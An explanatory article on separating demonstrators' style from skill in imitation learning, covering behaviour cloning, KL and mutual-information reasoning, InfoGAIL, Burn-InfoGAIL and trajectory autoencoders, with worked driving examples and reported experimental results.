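# Latent style variables in imitation learning: separating a demonstrator's style from skill

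## How demonstrators differ in style and in skill

Imitation learning trains a program to do a task from recordings of people or other programs doing it. The recordings usually come from several demonstrators, who differ in how they do the task and in how well they do it. Some methods give the program an extra input, called a latent style variable, to account for differences in style, so that training does not mistake an unusual but good demonstration for a poor one. The recordings have no style labels, so the method has to infer the variable from behaviour alone.

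### Demonstrations, policies and return

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions. For a driver, the state might be the car's speed, its position and the surrounding traffic, and the action might be the steering angle and pedal pressure. The program that learns from these records is called a policy, written π(a | s), and it gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

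To say how well a policy does, one needs a reward r(s, a), a number that scores each step. The return is the sum of these rewards over a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's expected return is

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

which is the measure of task performance that Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, use. In plain imitation learning the learner never sees the reward. It has only the states and the actions, and most of the difficulty in telling style from skill starts there.

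The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the state as the input and the demonstrated action as the label. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy π.

### One policy for people who act differently

Suppose a slow car blocks a wide track, and half the drivers steer left around it (−1) while half steer right (+1). A network that outputs a single steering value and is trained to minimise squared error will do best by outputting the mean, 0, which steers straight into the car. If 80 drivers go left and 20 go right, the mean is −0.6, which none of the drivers chose. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same example, in which a racing driver passes an obstacle on either side and the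 cloned policy hits it.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also found this failure in experiments. Their paper, *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested four navigation tasks with between two and sixteen valid routes. A policy with a single output followed the average of the valid routes, which was itself invalid, and never succeeded on any of the tasks. The same kind of policy also scored 0% on a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. *Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration* (Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) describes early work on pilots who all flew the same flight plan. Averaging their trajectories gave worse results than using a single trajectory, and researchers found it more practical to learn from one pilot and disregard the others.

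A policy that outputs a full distribution doesn't have to average the demonstrators' actions. Trained on the 80 drivers who go left and the 20 who go right, it can learn to go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. But if the robot always takes the most probable action, it goes left every time, and the 20 drivers have no effect on its behavior.

KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, helps to explain which of these outcomes to expect. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

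KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. Let p be the drivers' behaviour when half go left round a tree and half go right, and let q be a policy that always goes left. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because q gives no probability to something half the drivers do, while KL(q ‖ p) is only ln 2, about 0.693. With unlimited data, behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the policy, which is the order that gives the infinite value here. A policy too simple to have two peaks must therefore spread over both sides, and its most probable action falls between them. Ke and colleagues recommend the reverse order, under which the policy settles on one side, depending on how training starts and on the mix of demonstrations. They think this is fine for many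 tasks, since any one safe route will do. That is surely true of getting round a tree, although the policy does lose the other route.

Researchers disagree about how often averaging does real damage. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared plain regression with policies that sample from a learned distribution on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Regression performed about as well on most tasks and fell behind on a few that need high precision. Even in states picked for their ambiguity, such as a T-shaped block that the robot could push from either side, the sampled actions formed one cluster. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct choices per state in several of the same benchmarks. Three had values between 1.00 and 1.07, compared with about 2.3 for the tissue-grasping data over the longer of two time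 horizons. So the standard benchmarks contain little of the disagreement that latent style variables are supposed to handle. One of Datres and colleagues' policies had collapsed to a single grasp and still succeeded 85% of the time, so a success rate won't show that a style has disappeared as long as the remaining one works.

### Where style ends and skill begins

Style is a recurring way of doing a task, as opposed to how well it turns out. Skill is how well a demonstrator tends to do the task by a stated standard. Quality is how well a single demonstration or action does by that standard, usually measured by return. A skilled driver can give a low-quality demonstration on a bad day.

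Traffic psychologists make much the same distinction. Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017), in *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, adopt a definition of driving style as a habitual way of driving that is characteristic of a driver or group, and contrast it with the perceptual, motor and cognitive abilities that make up driving skill. Under several of the definitions collected in *The Bulgarian Version of the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory*, style is also something a driver chooses. Drivers do not always keep to one habitual style, though. In the simulator experiment reported in *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment*, 13 participants kept one style throughout and ten moved between styles.

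There are two ways to make the definition of style exact, and they disagree about cost. On the narrow definition, a difference is one of style only if it leaves return unchanged: the policies act differently and J is the same for both. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, come close to this. They write demonstrator i's reward as

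R⁽ⁱ⁾ = R⁽⁰⁾ + αᵢ R̃⁽ⁱ⁾,

where R⁽⁰⁾ is a task reward that everyone shares, R̃⁽ⁱ⁾ a personal reward for a strategy, and αᵢ its weight. They assume that all the demonstrations are near-optimal on the shared part. Tennis players all want to win, in their example, but one rushes the net after serving and another waits to counter-attack.

Under the broad definition, any recognisable way of doing the task is a style, even one that performs worse. Petitbois and colleagues use a definition like this and note that a crawling policy may be unable to match the speed of a running one. The driving groups in the electroencephalography experiment are also styles in this broad sense, since the "aggressive" group had more collisions than the "conservative" one.

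On a symmetrical, otherwise empty track, passing another car on the left or on the right earns the same return, and the difference is one of style under both definitions. But this classification depends on the reward. If the law forbids passing on the right and the reward includes a penalty for breaking the law, the same difference becomes one of quality.

It is harder to tell whether a slow, careful driver differs from others in style or in skill. Suppose three drivers take the same route, and each driver's return is minus the number of minutes taken, minus w for each time they brake hard, where w is the weight on comfort.

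| Driver | Minutes | Hard brakings | Return, w = 0 | Return, w = 0.8 | Return, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 20 | 6 | −20 | −24.8 | −32 |
| Careful | 24 | 1 | −24 | −24.8 | −26 |
| Inexperienced, brakes late | 21 | 9 | −21 | −28.2 | −39 |

If reward is speed alone, the careful driver is less skilled than both the brisk driver and the beginner. At w = 0.8 the careful and brisk drivers tie, so under the narrow definition the whole difference between them is style. At w = 2 the brisk driver is less skilled than the careful one. The rankings change even though the recordings are the same in every column. Under the broad definition, careful driving is a style at any w, which is convenient, but calling it a style doesn't settle whether a policy should copy it.

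The beginner who brakes late does worse than the brisk driver however much weight is given to comfort, so the late braking is a lack of skill under the narrow definition. Under the broad definition it is a style, because it is a recognisable habit. Requiring a style to be chosen would exclude it, since the beginner would presumably rather brake earlier. But a racing driver brakes late on purpose, and a recording of one corner may look the same for both drivers.

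Itkonen and colleagues had 15 people in a driving simulator follow a car through the same speed changes for roughly 30 kilometres. Some followed closely and jerkily, while others kept further back and drove smoothly. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a common engineering indicator of discomfort. Which group drove better depends on whether one judges them by how closely they followed or how smoothly they drove. The word "skill" can also cover different abilities. In *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers*, a questionnaire study, people who rated their vehicle handling highly tended to rate their safety skills lower.

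### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no number of recordings can reveal the right standard without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the more or less rational process that turns a reward into a policy, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output π. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. If a planner p with reward R fits the behaviour, then a planner that does the reverse of p, with reward −R, fits it too and is about as simple.

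For the careful driver, this means that "competent, and values comfort" and "clumsy, and values speed" can explain the same recordings equally well. Choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the recordings, such as a stated reward or a limit on the kinds of mistake people make. The theorem does not rule out methods that make such an assumption, but their results then depend substantially on it, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the algorithm.

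Researchers have made very different ones. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone is near-optimal at the task, so the driver's slowness has to be a preference. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, define a demonstrator's expertise αᵢ as the probability that a recorded state-action pair came from one optimal policy, common to all:

ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ ρ\*(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) ρˢᵘᵇ(s, a).

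Here ρᵢ is the distribution of demonstrator i's data, and ρ\* and ρˢᵘᵇ are the distributions that the optimal policy and a suboptimal one produce. All demonstrators share these two components and differ only in α. The optimal policy could choose a side at random, passing on each half the time, but then every perfect expert would have to do the same. Two drivers who always pass on opposite sides therefore cannot both have α = 1. If some demonstrators have a preference that others lack, the model can represent it only as a difference in expertise.

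The choice matters little for a robot that overtakes cars, but it matters more when researchers collect demonstrations to learn what people want. Paleja and Gombolay imagine a robot scrub nurse that hands instruments to surgeons, who have different preferences for the same procedure. Suppose 80 surgeons out of 100 want one instrument first and 20 want another, and their operations go equally well. A method that treats every departure from the majority as error will give the 20 little or no influence, so the robot will keep handing them the wrong instrument. But if the method instead treats every departure as a preference, it will preserve mistakes such as the beginner's late braking.

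### Latent codes and mutual information

A latent code is a hidden variable z, discrete or continuous, that the policy receives along with the state, so π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, z). If z = 1 comes to mean passing on the left and z = 2 passing on the right, each value has one sensible action, and the policy has no conflicting actions to average. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) introduced a method of this kind for demonstrations that vary in both expertise and preferred strategy.

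Adding the input does not ensure that the policy uses it. Li and colleagues observe that training could simply leave the code without effect, and so they reward high mutual information between the code and the behaviour. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, for a code Z and the states S that the policy visits, as

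I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

A code with two equally likely values has an uncertainty of H(Z) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats before anyone sees the car. If one value always produces a pass on the left and the other always a pass on the right, seeing which side the car takes removes all the uncertainty. The mutual information between the code and the side is then 0.693 nats, the most a two-valued code can carry. If both values produce left and right equally often, the mutual information is zero. If the side matches the code nine times in ten, it is 0.368 nats, a little over half the maximum. Datres and colleagues show that to reproduce K equally common ways of acting without error, a code must carry at least ln K nats of information about the action beyond what the state already gives, or 2.77 nats for sixteen routes.

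This quantity does not measure return, so a code that separates the careful driver from the late-braking beginner can reach 0.693 nats, as can a code for left and right.

Many papers call a latent code of this kind a "skill", which makes the difference between style and skill easy to overlook. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) represents a skill by a latent variable together with the policy conditioned on it, and *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) uses the word in the same way. In this literature the agent often trains without a task reward, so there is no standard for judging a skill good or bad. If a simulated robot learns five distinguishable ways to fall over, they count as five skills. "Behaviour type" is a safer name.

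## InfoGAIL: learning a code for each way of driving

InfoGAIL adds a latent code to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon presented in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). GAIL runs the policy in a simulator and trains it until its behaviour is hard to tell from the demonstrations. InfoGAIL also uses a network that predicts the code from the policy's behaviour, so that training favours policies that act differently under different codes.

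### How GAIL compares a policy with the demonstrations

Behaviour cloning fits the action in each recorded state and nothing else. If the cloned policy steers slightly wide, the car reaches a position that no demonstrator recorded, the next action is less reliable, and the errors build up. GAIL deals with this by matching the states that the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. For a policy π, Ho and Ermon use the occupancy measure

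ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

which is how often the policy reaches state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure ρᴱ exactly also acts as the demonstrator does.

An exact match isn't practical. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in a limited set of recordings, and an exact match would forbid the policy to produce any of them. GAIL therefore trains a second network, the discriminator D(s, a), to output a number near 1 for pairs from the policy and near 0 for pairs from the demonstrations. Training looks for the policy that minimises, and the discriminator that maximises, the same expression:

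Eπ[ log D(s, a) ] + Eᴱ[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λ H(π).

Here Eπ averages over the policy's rollouts, Eᴱ averages over the demonstrations, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which favours varied actions.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ / (ρ + ρᴱ). If the policy produces a pair three times as often as the demonstrators do, D is 0.75 for that pair, and if it produces the pair a third as often, D is 0.25. The policy update minimizes the expected value of log D, which is −0.29 in the first case and −1.39 in the second, so the update moves the policy towards pairs that it produces too rarely. When the two distributions match, D is 0.5 everywhere and gives the policy no further training signal.

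With the best discriminator, the first two terms equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ and ρᴱ, apart from a constant. Ho and Ermon define this divergence as the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to their average. Unlike KL divergence, it is always finite and doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.432 for the policy that always goes left round the tree when half the drivers go right.

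The simulator is a black box, so GAIL can't directly compute how a change in the policy changes the states it reaches. Instead, it uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how to improve the policy from sampled rollouts and limits how far the policy moves in one step. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It equalled the expert on a simulated humanoid, where behaviour cloning never got above 60%. But GAIL needed about as much time in the simulator as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

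GAIL can in principle imitate drivers who pass on different sides, because the average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a single policy that passes on the left part of the time. In practice, adversarial training often learns only some of the behaviours in the data, and even a policy that learned to pass on both sides would offer no way to choose between them. Li and colleagues found another problem when they trained GAIL on passes from both sides. Their car overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. They attributed this to the discriminator, which receives one state-action pair at a time. A policy can match most of the pairs without ever producing a whole trajectory like a demonstrator's.

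### One round of InfoGAIL training

Li and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from a mixture of policies and that a hidden code c selects one policy for each trajectory. They also assume that the probabilities p(c) are known before training. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of codes from p(c). With two equally likely codes, this is a series of coin tosses.
2. Run the policy π(a | s, c) in the simulator, and keep the code fixed for the whole rollout.
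3. Take equal numbers of state-action pairs from the rollouts and the demonstrations, and update the discriminator as in GAIL.
4. Update the posterior network Q, which takes a pair from a rollout and predicts the code behind it. The program drew the code itself, so the right answer is available and this is ordinary classification.
5. Update the policy with TRPO to lower log D and to raise the log-probability that Q gives to the code actually drawn.

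InfoGAIL adds one term, −λ₁ L(π, Q), to GAIL's objective. L estimates the mutual information between the code and the behaviour, and λ₁ sets the term's weight.

The extra term comes from an image-generation method that Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) described in *InfoGAN*. They trained a network on unlabelled images to produce handwritten digits, and gave it a code with ten values. With the extra term, the code soon carried the maximum possible information, ln 10 or 2.30 nats, and each value came to stand largely for one digit. The network left the code almost unused when they trained it without the term.

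Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) developed nearly the same method at the same time in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. They also add a reward of log p(i | s, a) to GAIL, where i is the code. They derive it from the goal of a policy whose actions are varied overall but predictable given the code. On a simulated two-legged walker, their policy learned to run forwards, run backwards and jump under three different codes, while the version without the extra reward jumped under all three.

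### The bound on mutual information

For a code c and a trajectory τ, the mutual information that InfoGAIL is meant to increase is

I(c; τ) = H(c) + E[ log P(c | τ) ],

where P(c | τ) is the true probability of each code given the trajectory. Computing P would require knowing how likely the policy is to produce τ under every code. Q(c | τ) stands in for it, and the difference between the two is a KL divergence:

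E[ log P(c | τ) ] = E[ log Q(c | τ) ] + E[ KL( P(· | τ) ‖ Q(· | τ) ) ].

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller. This gives

L = E[ log Q(c | τ) ] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ).

The gap between L and the true mutual information is the average KL divergence from P to Q, which is zero when Q equals P. L is easy to estimate because it only requires drawing a code, running the policy and computing the code's log-probability under Q.

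In the earlier example, where a two-valued code matches the side of the pass nine times in ten, H(c) is 0.693 nats and the true mutual information is 0.368. The bound depends on the probability Q assigns to each code value given a trajectory.

| Probability Q gives to the matching code | E[ log Q ] | Bound L (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.000 |
| 0.7 | −0.441 | 0.252 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.368 |
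| 0.99 | −0.470 | 0.224 |

The side matches the code in nine passes out of ten, so the bound equals the true mutual information only when Q gives the match a probability of 0.9. An overconfident Q does worse than a cautious one here because it is penalized heavily for the one pass in ten that goes the other way. Training Q moves its estimate towards 0.9, while training the policy raises the true mutual information.

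Li and colleagues replace Q(c | τ) with Q(c | s, a), which predicts the code from a single frame and action, because feeding whole trajectories of camera images to a network would take too much computation. The result is still a lower bound on I(c; τ), since one frame can't carry more information about the code than the trajectory it came from, but the bound can be much looser. Suppose the pass takes up 40 of 100 frames and the policy drives identically under both codes in the other 60. The whole trajectory carries 0.693 nats about the code, while a frame picked at random carries 0.4 × 0.693, or 0.277.

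This encourages the policy to make its two behaviours differ for longer, for instance by moving to one side well before it reaches the slow car, because doing so raises the single-frame figure. Only the discriminator counteracts this. Single frames also omit the order of events. If one driver does a fast lap and then a slow one, and another does the reverse, their individual frames may look the same. Q(c | τ) could separate these drivers but Q(c | s, a) could not. The driving policy has a little memory, though, since its input includes the car's velocity and its last two actions.

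### Why a high score need not describe the demonstrators

Every expectation in L is taken over codes that the program draws and rollouts that the policy then produces. The demonstrations have no codes, so L can't include them. A high value of L therefore means that the policy's behaviours are easy to tell apart, but not necessarily that they divide the demonstrators in a useful way.

Li and colleagues start from a policy trained by behaviour cloning. After that, the demonstrations affect training only through the discriminator, which receives their state-action pairs mixed together and never receives the code. It can penalise a pass that no driver would make, but it can't determine whether a left pass belongs with code 1 or code 2. *Situated GAIL* (2019) notes that, as a result, InfoGAIL also cannot learn a separate reward function for each code.

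The known probabilities p(c) can also cause trouble. Suppose 80 of 100 drivers pass on the left and 20 on the right, but the user has made two codes equally likely. The policy can match the pooled data exactly by always going left under code 1 and going left 60% of the time under code 2. Counting only the side of the pass, the code then carries 0.164 nats. Giving each code its own side raises this to 0.693 nats, but it also raises the share of right-hand passes from 20% to 50%. If each pass is treated as a single state-action pair, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the drivers is then 0.101, so this split gets a better total than the exact match once λ₁ is above roughly 0.19. The user may want that if both sides are equally good, but it would be a bad result if the 20 drivers had made a mistake.

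*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) criticizes drawing the code at random, because the code may not suit any particular driver. To address this, Burn-InfoGAIL infers the code from a stretch of real driving.

### Three circles

Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL on a toy problem in which an agent moves across a plane at constant speed and chooses only its direction. The demonstrations trace three different circular paths. Behaviour cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL all used the same network and the same three-valued code, but only InfoGAIL had the information term. The cloned policy drifted away from the circles. GAIL produced circles but did not separate the three paths, while InfoGAIL produced a different one for each code. They plot the trajectories but report no score.

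Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* and got a worse result for InfoGAIL. The agent earned up to one point per step for staying close to the right circle, over 1,000 steps. InfoGAIL averaged 766.0, compared with 998.3 for the expert, and did not separate the paths properly. Their own method, which tries each code on a demonstration and trains with the one that best predicts the demonstrated actions, scored 992.1. On a harder task, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks in six directions, InfoGAIL scored −14.5 and the expert 1,031.7.

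These figures come from researchers with a competing method, though they tried a range of weights for the information term and reported the best training iteration for every method. They also pre-trained InfoGAIL's policy by behaviour cloning with randomly drawn codes, which presumably taught it to ignore the code before the main training. I would not take the exact scores too seriously, but they suggest that InfoGAIL's clean separation in the original plot depends on details of the training.

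### Turning and overtaking

The other two tests used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, with demonstrations that people recorded by driving manually. In one test, the driver took a turn in the inner or outer lane, and in the other, the driver passed another car on the left or right. Both tests used 80 trajectories of 100 frames and a code with two equally likely values.

Li and colleagues had to change the basic method to make it work on camera images. They took visual features from a network already trained to recognise objects. They also used a Wasserstein discriminator, which outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability and is less prone to mode collapse. Finally, they gave the policy a constant reward for every step before it crashed or left the road, so the training was not pure imitation.

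At the start of training the policy drove much the same way under both codes and often crashed. The trajectories then moved apart, and by the end nearly all of them followed the route that went with their code. To see whether the code also fitted the human driving, Li and colleagues ran the trained Q on state-action pairs from the demonstrations and compared its answers with the true routes. For turning, almost all the answers were right. For passing, they compared Q with several other methods:

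| Method | Accuracy on passing |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| K-means | 55.4% |
| PCA | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | 81.9% |
| SVM | 85.8% |
| CNN | 90.8% |

K-means groups similar inputs, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, both without labels. The support vector machine (SVM) and the convolutional neural network (CNN) are classifiers trained on labelled examples. InfoGAIL came within four percentage points of the SVM without any labels, which is the best evidence in the paper that the code captured something real about the drivers. It is also stronger evidence than a high value of L would be, because Q had trained only on the policy's rollouts. The accuracy is per frame, and some frames probably don't show which side the driver will choose. That would explain why even the CNN misclassified 9%. Combining the predictions over a whole trajectory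 would presumably give a higher accuracy.

### What the driving tests leave open

Li and colleagues meant InfoGAIL to handle differences in expertise as well as strategy, but their test data varied only in route, so the tests can't show what the code would do with a difference in skill. If half of the 80 passes had come from beginners who braked late, a two-valued code could have stood for either the side of the pass or the driver's experience, and no term in the objective would have determined which. The researchers supplied a reward for not crashing, which encourages better driving, but it applies equally under both codes.

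The number of codes also matched the number of routes in every test, with three codes for three circles and two for two lanes or two sides. Someone with unlabelled recordings of real traffic would not usually know how many routes there were.

The InfoGAIL paper concludes that its method can distinguish behaviours in human driving while learning a policy that can outperform the human experts, but these two results come from different experiments. In the experiment that compared performance, a person drove as fast as possible without colliding and recorded 20 trajectories of 500 frames. The best policy covered an average distance of 1226.68, compared with the human's 1203.51. This policy is labelled "InfoGAIL (Ours)" in the table, but none of the policies in that experiment had a latent code, and the best one received an added reward for speed. Without that reward, the distance fell to 1123.89,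 below the human's. The experiment therefore supports the added reward and the other changes to training, but it does not test whether a style code improves performance.

### Too many codes or too few

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the user has to choose the number of codes before training. With K equally likely codes, the maximum of the information term is ln K, however many behaviours the data contain. If K is too large and two codes cover the same behaviour, the term stays below this maximum as long as the policy acts the same under both. Training therefore rewards the policy for acting differently under each.

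Hausman and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated robot arm. The demonstrations reached a single target in one consistent way, but a policy given two codes reached it by a different route under each. They made such a split easier by training on only a sample of the demonstrated pairs, which left the discriminator with less to compare. They present this as a way to discover new solutions, which is reasonable if the aim is variety. But it would mislead anyone who wants to know how the demonstrators differ, because the demonstrations did not contain that difference. Hausman and colleagues also tried a continuous code, which removes the need to choose the number of codes. With it, the policy found both targets when there were two, but only two when there were four.

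Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest experiment on the number of codes, in *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*. Their method, CASSI, also combines adversarial imitation with a reward for recognisable codes. They mixed recordings of six known gaits of a four-legged robot, including a trot, a crawl and a leap, and cut them into clips of eight time steps. A separate classifier, trained on the true labels, then classified the policy's motion under each code. With six codes, each gait got its own code, but with more or fewer, some codes produced motions that were classified as a mixture of gaits.

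They explain this by picturing the gaits as the corners of a shape. The imitation reward keeps the policy inside the shape, and the reward for recognisable codes pushes the behaviours apart. With six codes, each can occupy its own corner. Any extra codes end up in the interior, and when there are too few, they can be far apart without all being at corners. The mixed gaits still followed speed commands well, and Li, Blaes and colleagues call them novel and useful. But training rewarded the policy for following those commands, so this doesn't show that mixing styles is generally safe. A mixture of passing on the left and passing on the right could steer the car towards the obstacle.

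A model can miss some behaviours even when it has as many codes as there are behaviours. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) adds latent codes to policies that already produce several behaviours, and four codes failed to capture all four known behaviours. The network that inferred the codes relied on which states the policy visited, and it sometimes used up a code by treating nearby states as separate behaviours. Raising the number of codes to 16 made one of the tested methods perform worse.

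One alternative is to group the demonstrations first and then train on the groups. In the gait data, a standard clustering method put 70.2% of the eight-step clips in the wrong group, but only 0.08% of the full 120-step trajectories. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when the behaviours were clearly separable and the number of groups was right, simple clustering followed by imitation beat Ess-InfoGAIL, a descendant of InfoGAIL that uses a few labels. Both results suggest that whole trajectories contain much information about style that single frames and short clips lack.

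## Codes inferred from recorded trajectories: Burn-InfoGAIL and trajectory autoencoders

InfoGAIL draws its code at random at the start of each rollout, so a rollout meant to continue a particular person's drive may switch to a different style. For example, a traffic simulator might start a car with a recorded driver's position, speed and heading, then let the policy take over. If that driver was cruising at 10 m/s well behind the next car and the random code is for aggressive driving, the simulated car will speed up and close the gap. *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2018) avoids this by inferring the code from the driver's own recording.

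### How Burn-InfoGAIL chooses a code

Kuefler and Kochenderfer call the stretch of recording before the handover a burn-in demonstration. In their experiments it lasts 50 time steps, or five seconds.

1. Take a burn-in demonstration. The network Q predicts a code for each of its state-action pairs, and the most frequent prediction becomes the code for the rollout.
2. Start the policy in the simulator from the state where the recording stopped, and keep that code fixed.
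3. Compare the rollout with the demonstrations using a critic, as in InfoGAIL's driving tests, and reward the policy for resembling them.
4. Train Q to recover, from the rollout, the code that it chose in step 1.

Q now sets the labels that it later has to predict, so it can predict them perfectly by giving every driver the same code. This happened when Kuefler and Kochenderfer trained without a safeguard, and the labels had nothing to do with the true driver classes. To prevent this, they add a term that rewards the entropy of the code distribution averaged over all the burn-in demonstrations, which is highest when Q uses every code equally often.

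That suits their data, in which they assume the classes are equally common. With 80 drivers who pass on the left and 20 who pass on the right, the term causes much the same problem as InfoGAIL's equally likely codes. Correct labels for those drivers have an entropy of 0.500 nats, while an even split has 0.693, so the term favours moving 30 of the drivers who pass on the left to the wrong code. Kuefler and Kochenderfer suggest replacing the term with one that allows uneven groups, but leave this to future work.

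### Four kinds of simulated driver

The demonstrators in this experiment were programs. A rule-based controller called the Intelligent Driver Model set each car's acceleration, and a second one, MOBIL, decided when to change lanes on an oval track. Kuefler and Kochenderfer made four classes of driver by changing the controllers' settings. Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, had introduced the same four classes with these settings:

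| Class | Desired speed (m/s) | Minimum gap (m) | Time headway (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 | 5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Tailgater | 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Speeder | 30 | 5 | 1.75 | 5 |
| Aggressive | 30 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 |

When two cars travel at the same speed, the following driver aims for a gap equal to the minimum gap plus the distance covered during the time headway. At 10 m/s, that is 3.5 metres for a tailgater and 22.5 metres for a passive driver. Each car's desired speed also varied slightly at random, so drivers in the same class did not all drive alike.

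Kuefler and Kochenderfer trained on 960 five-second demonstrations and compared the inferred codes with the true classes for another 480. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| Method | Class labels in training | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | No | 0.00 |
| InfoGAIL | No | 0.16 |
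| Autoencoder, then K-means | No | 0.24 |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | No | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder, then SVM | Yes | 0.22 |
| SVM | Yes | 0.95 |

Burn-InfoGAIL did better than the other methods that had no labels, but its code captured far less information about the classes than the recordings contained, as the SVM's 0.95 shows. The 0.38 is also somewhat inflated, because the model was chosen for having the highest adjusted mutual information in training. Computing that requires the true classes, which someone with unlabelled recordings would not have.

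The autoencoder in the table is Morton and Kochenderfer's. In their paper, its codes for the four classes formed largely separate clusters, but each simulation contained only one class, so that no aggressive driver would be stuck behind a passive one. In mixed traffic, fast cars bunch up behind slow ones, and five seconds of an aggressive driver in a queue may look much like five seconds of a tailgater. This could account for some of the drop to 0.24, in which case the code partly describes the traffic around the driver.

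Kuefler and Kochenderfer also set Burn-InfoGAIL's code by hand and observed how the car drove. One value produced fast driving with frequent lane changes, another produced slow driving with few, and the other two mostly fell in between. The code seems to have captured the contrast between aggressive and passive drivers better than it captured the two mixed classes.

### Deviation from the recorded drivers

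Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested each policy by starting it from 1,000 sampled situations and measuring how far its speed and position strayed from the expert's over 30 seconds. Burn-InfoGAIL had the lowest error over the longest period. GAIL kept to the driver's style for about ten seconds, presumably because it started at the driver's speed and little required it to change, and then drifted towards average driving. The autoencoder's policy held its speed nearly as well as Burn-InfoGAIL. But it had learned by behaviour cloning, without a simulator, and its small errors built up until it left the road on the first bend.

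The policies also spent very different amounts of time in trouble:

| Policy | Off the road | In collision | In reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| Autoencoder | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

These are shares of all time steps, and the test did not stop after a crash, so a car that left the road early could add to the first column for the rest of the 30 seconds. The demonstrators had negligible rates of all three. Kuefler and Kochenderfer do not give the rates for each class, but if the overall rates were negligible, even the tailgaters can't have crashed much. The learned policies therefore did not copy the crashes in the table from the demonstrators.

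So the four classes differed in manner but hardly at all in safety. On an open road, though, an aggressive driver covers three times as much ground as a passive one. If the reward is only for avoiding crashes, the classes are styles even on the narrow definition, but if it is for distance covered, the passive driver performs worse. Kuefler and Kochenderfer mention attentiveness as a hidden factor in how people drive, but none of their simulated drivers is inattentive, so their result applies only to competent drivers with different habits.

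### Encoding a whole demonstration

Another way to infer a code from a recording is to use a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a demonstration into a code and a decoder network tries to reproduce the demonstration from that code. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to imitation learning. Its encoder processes the demonstration's states in both directions and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution q(z | τ), from which the program draws a code z of 20 or 30 numbers. The decoder consists of a policy that predicts each action from the current state and the code, and a second part that predicts the next state.

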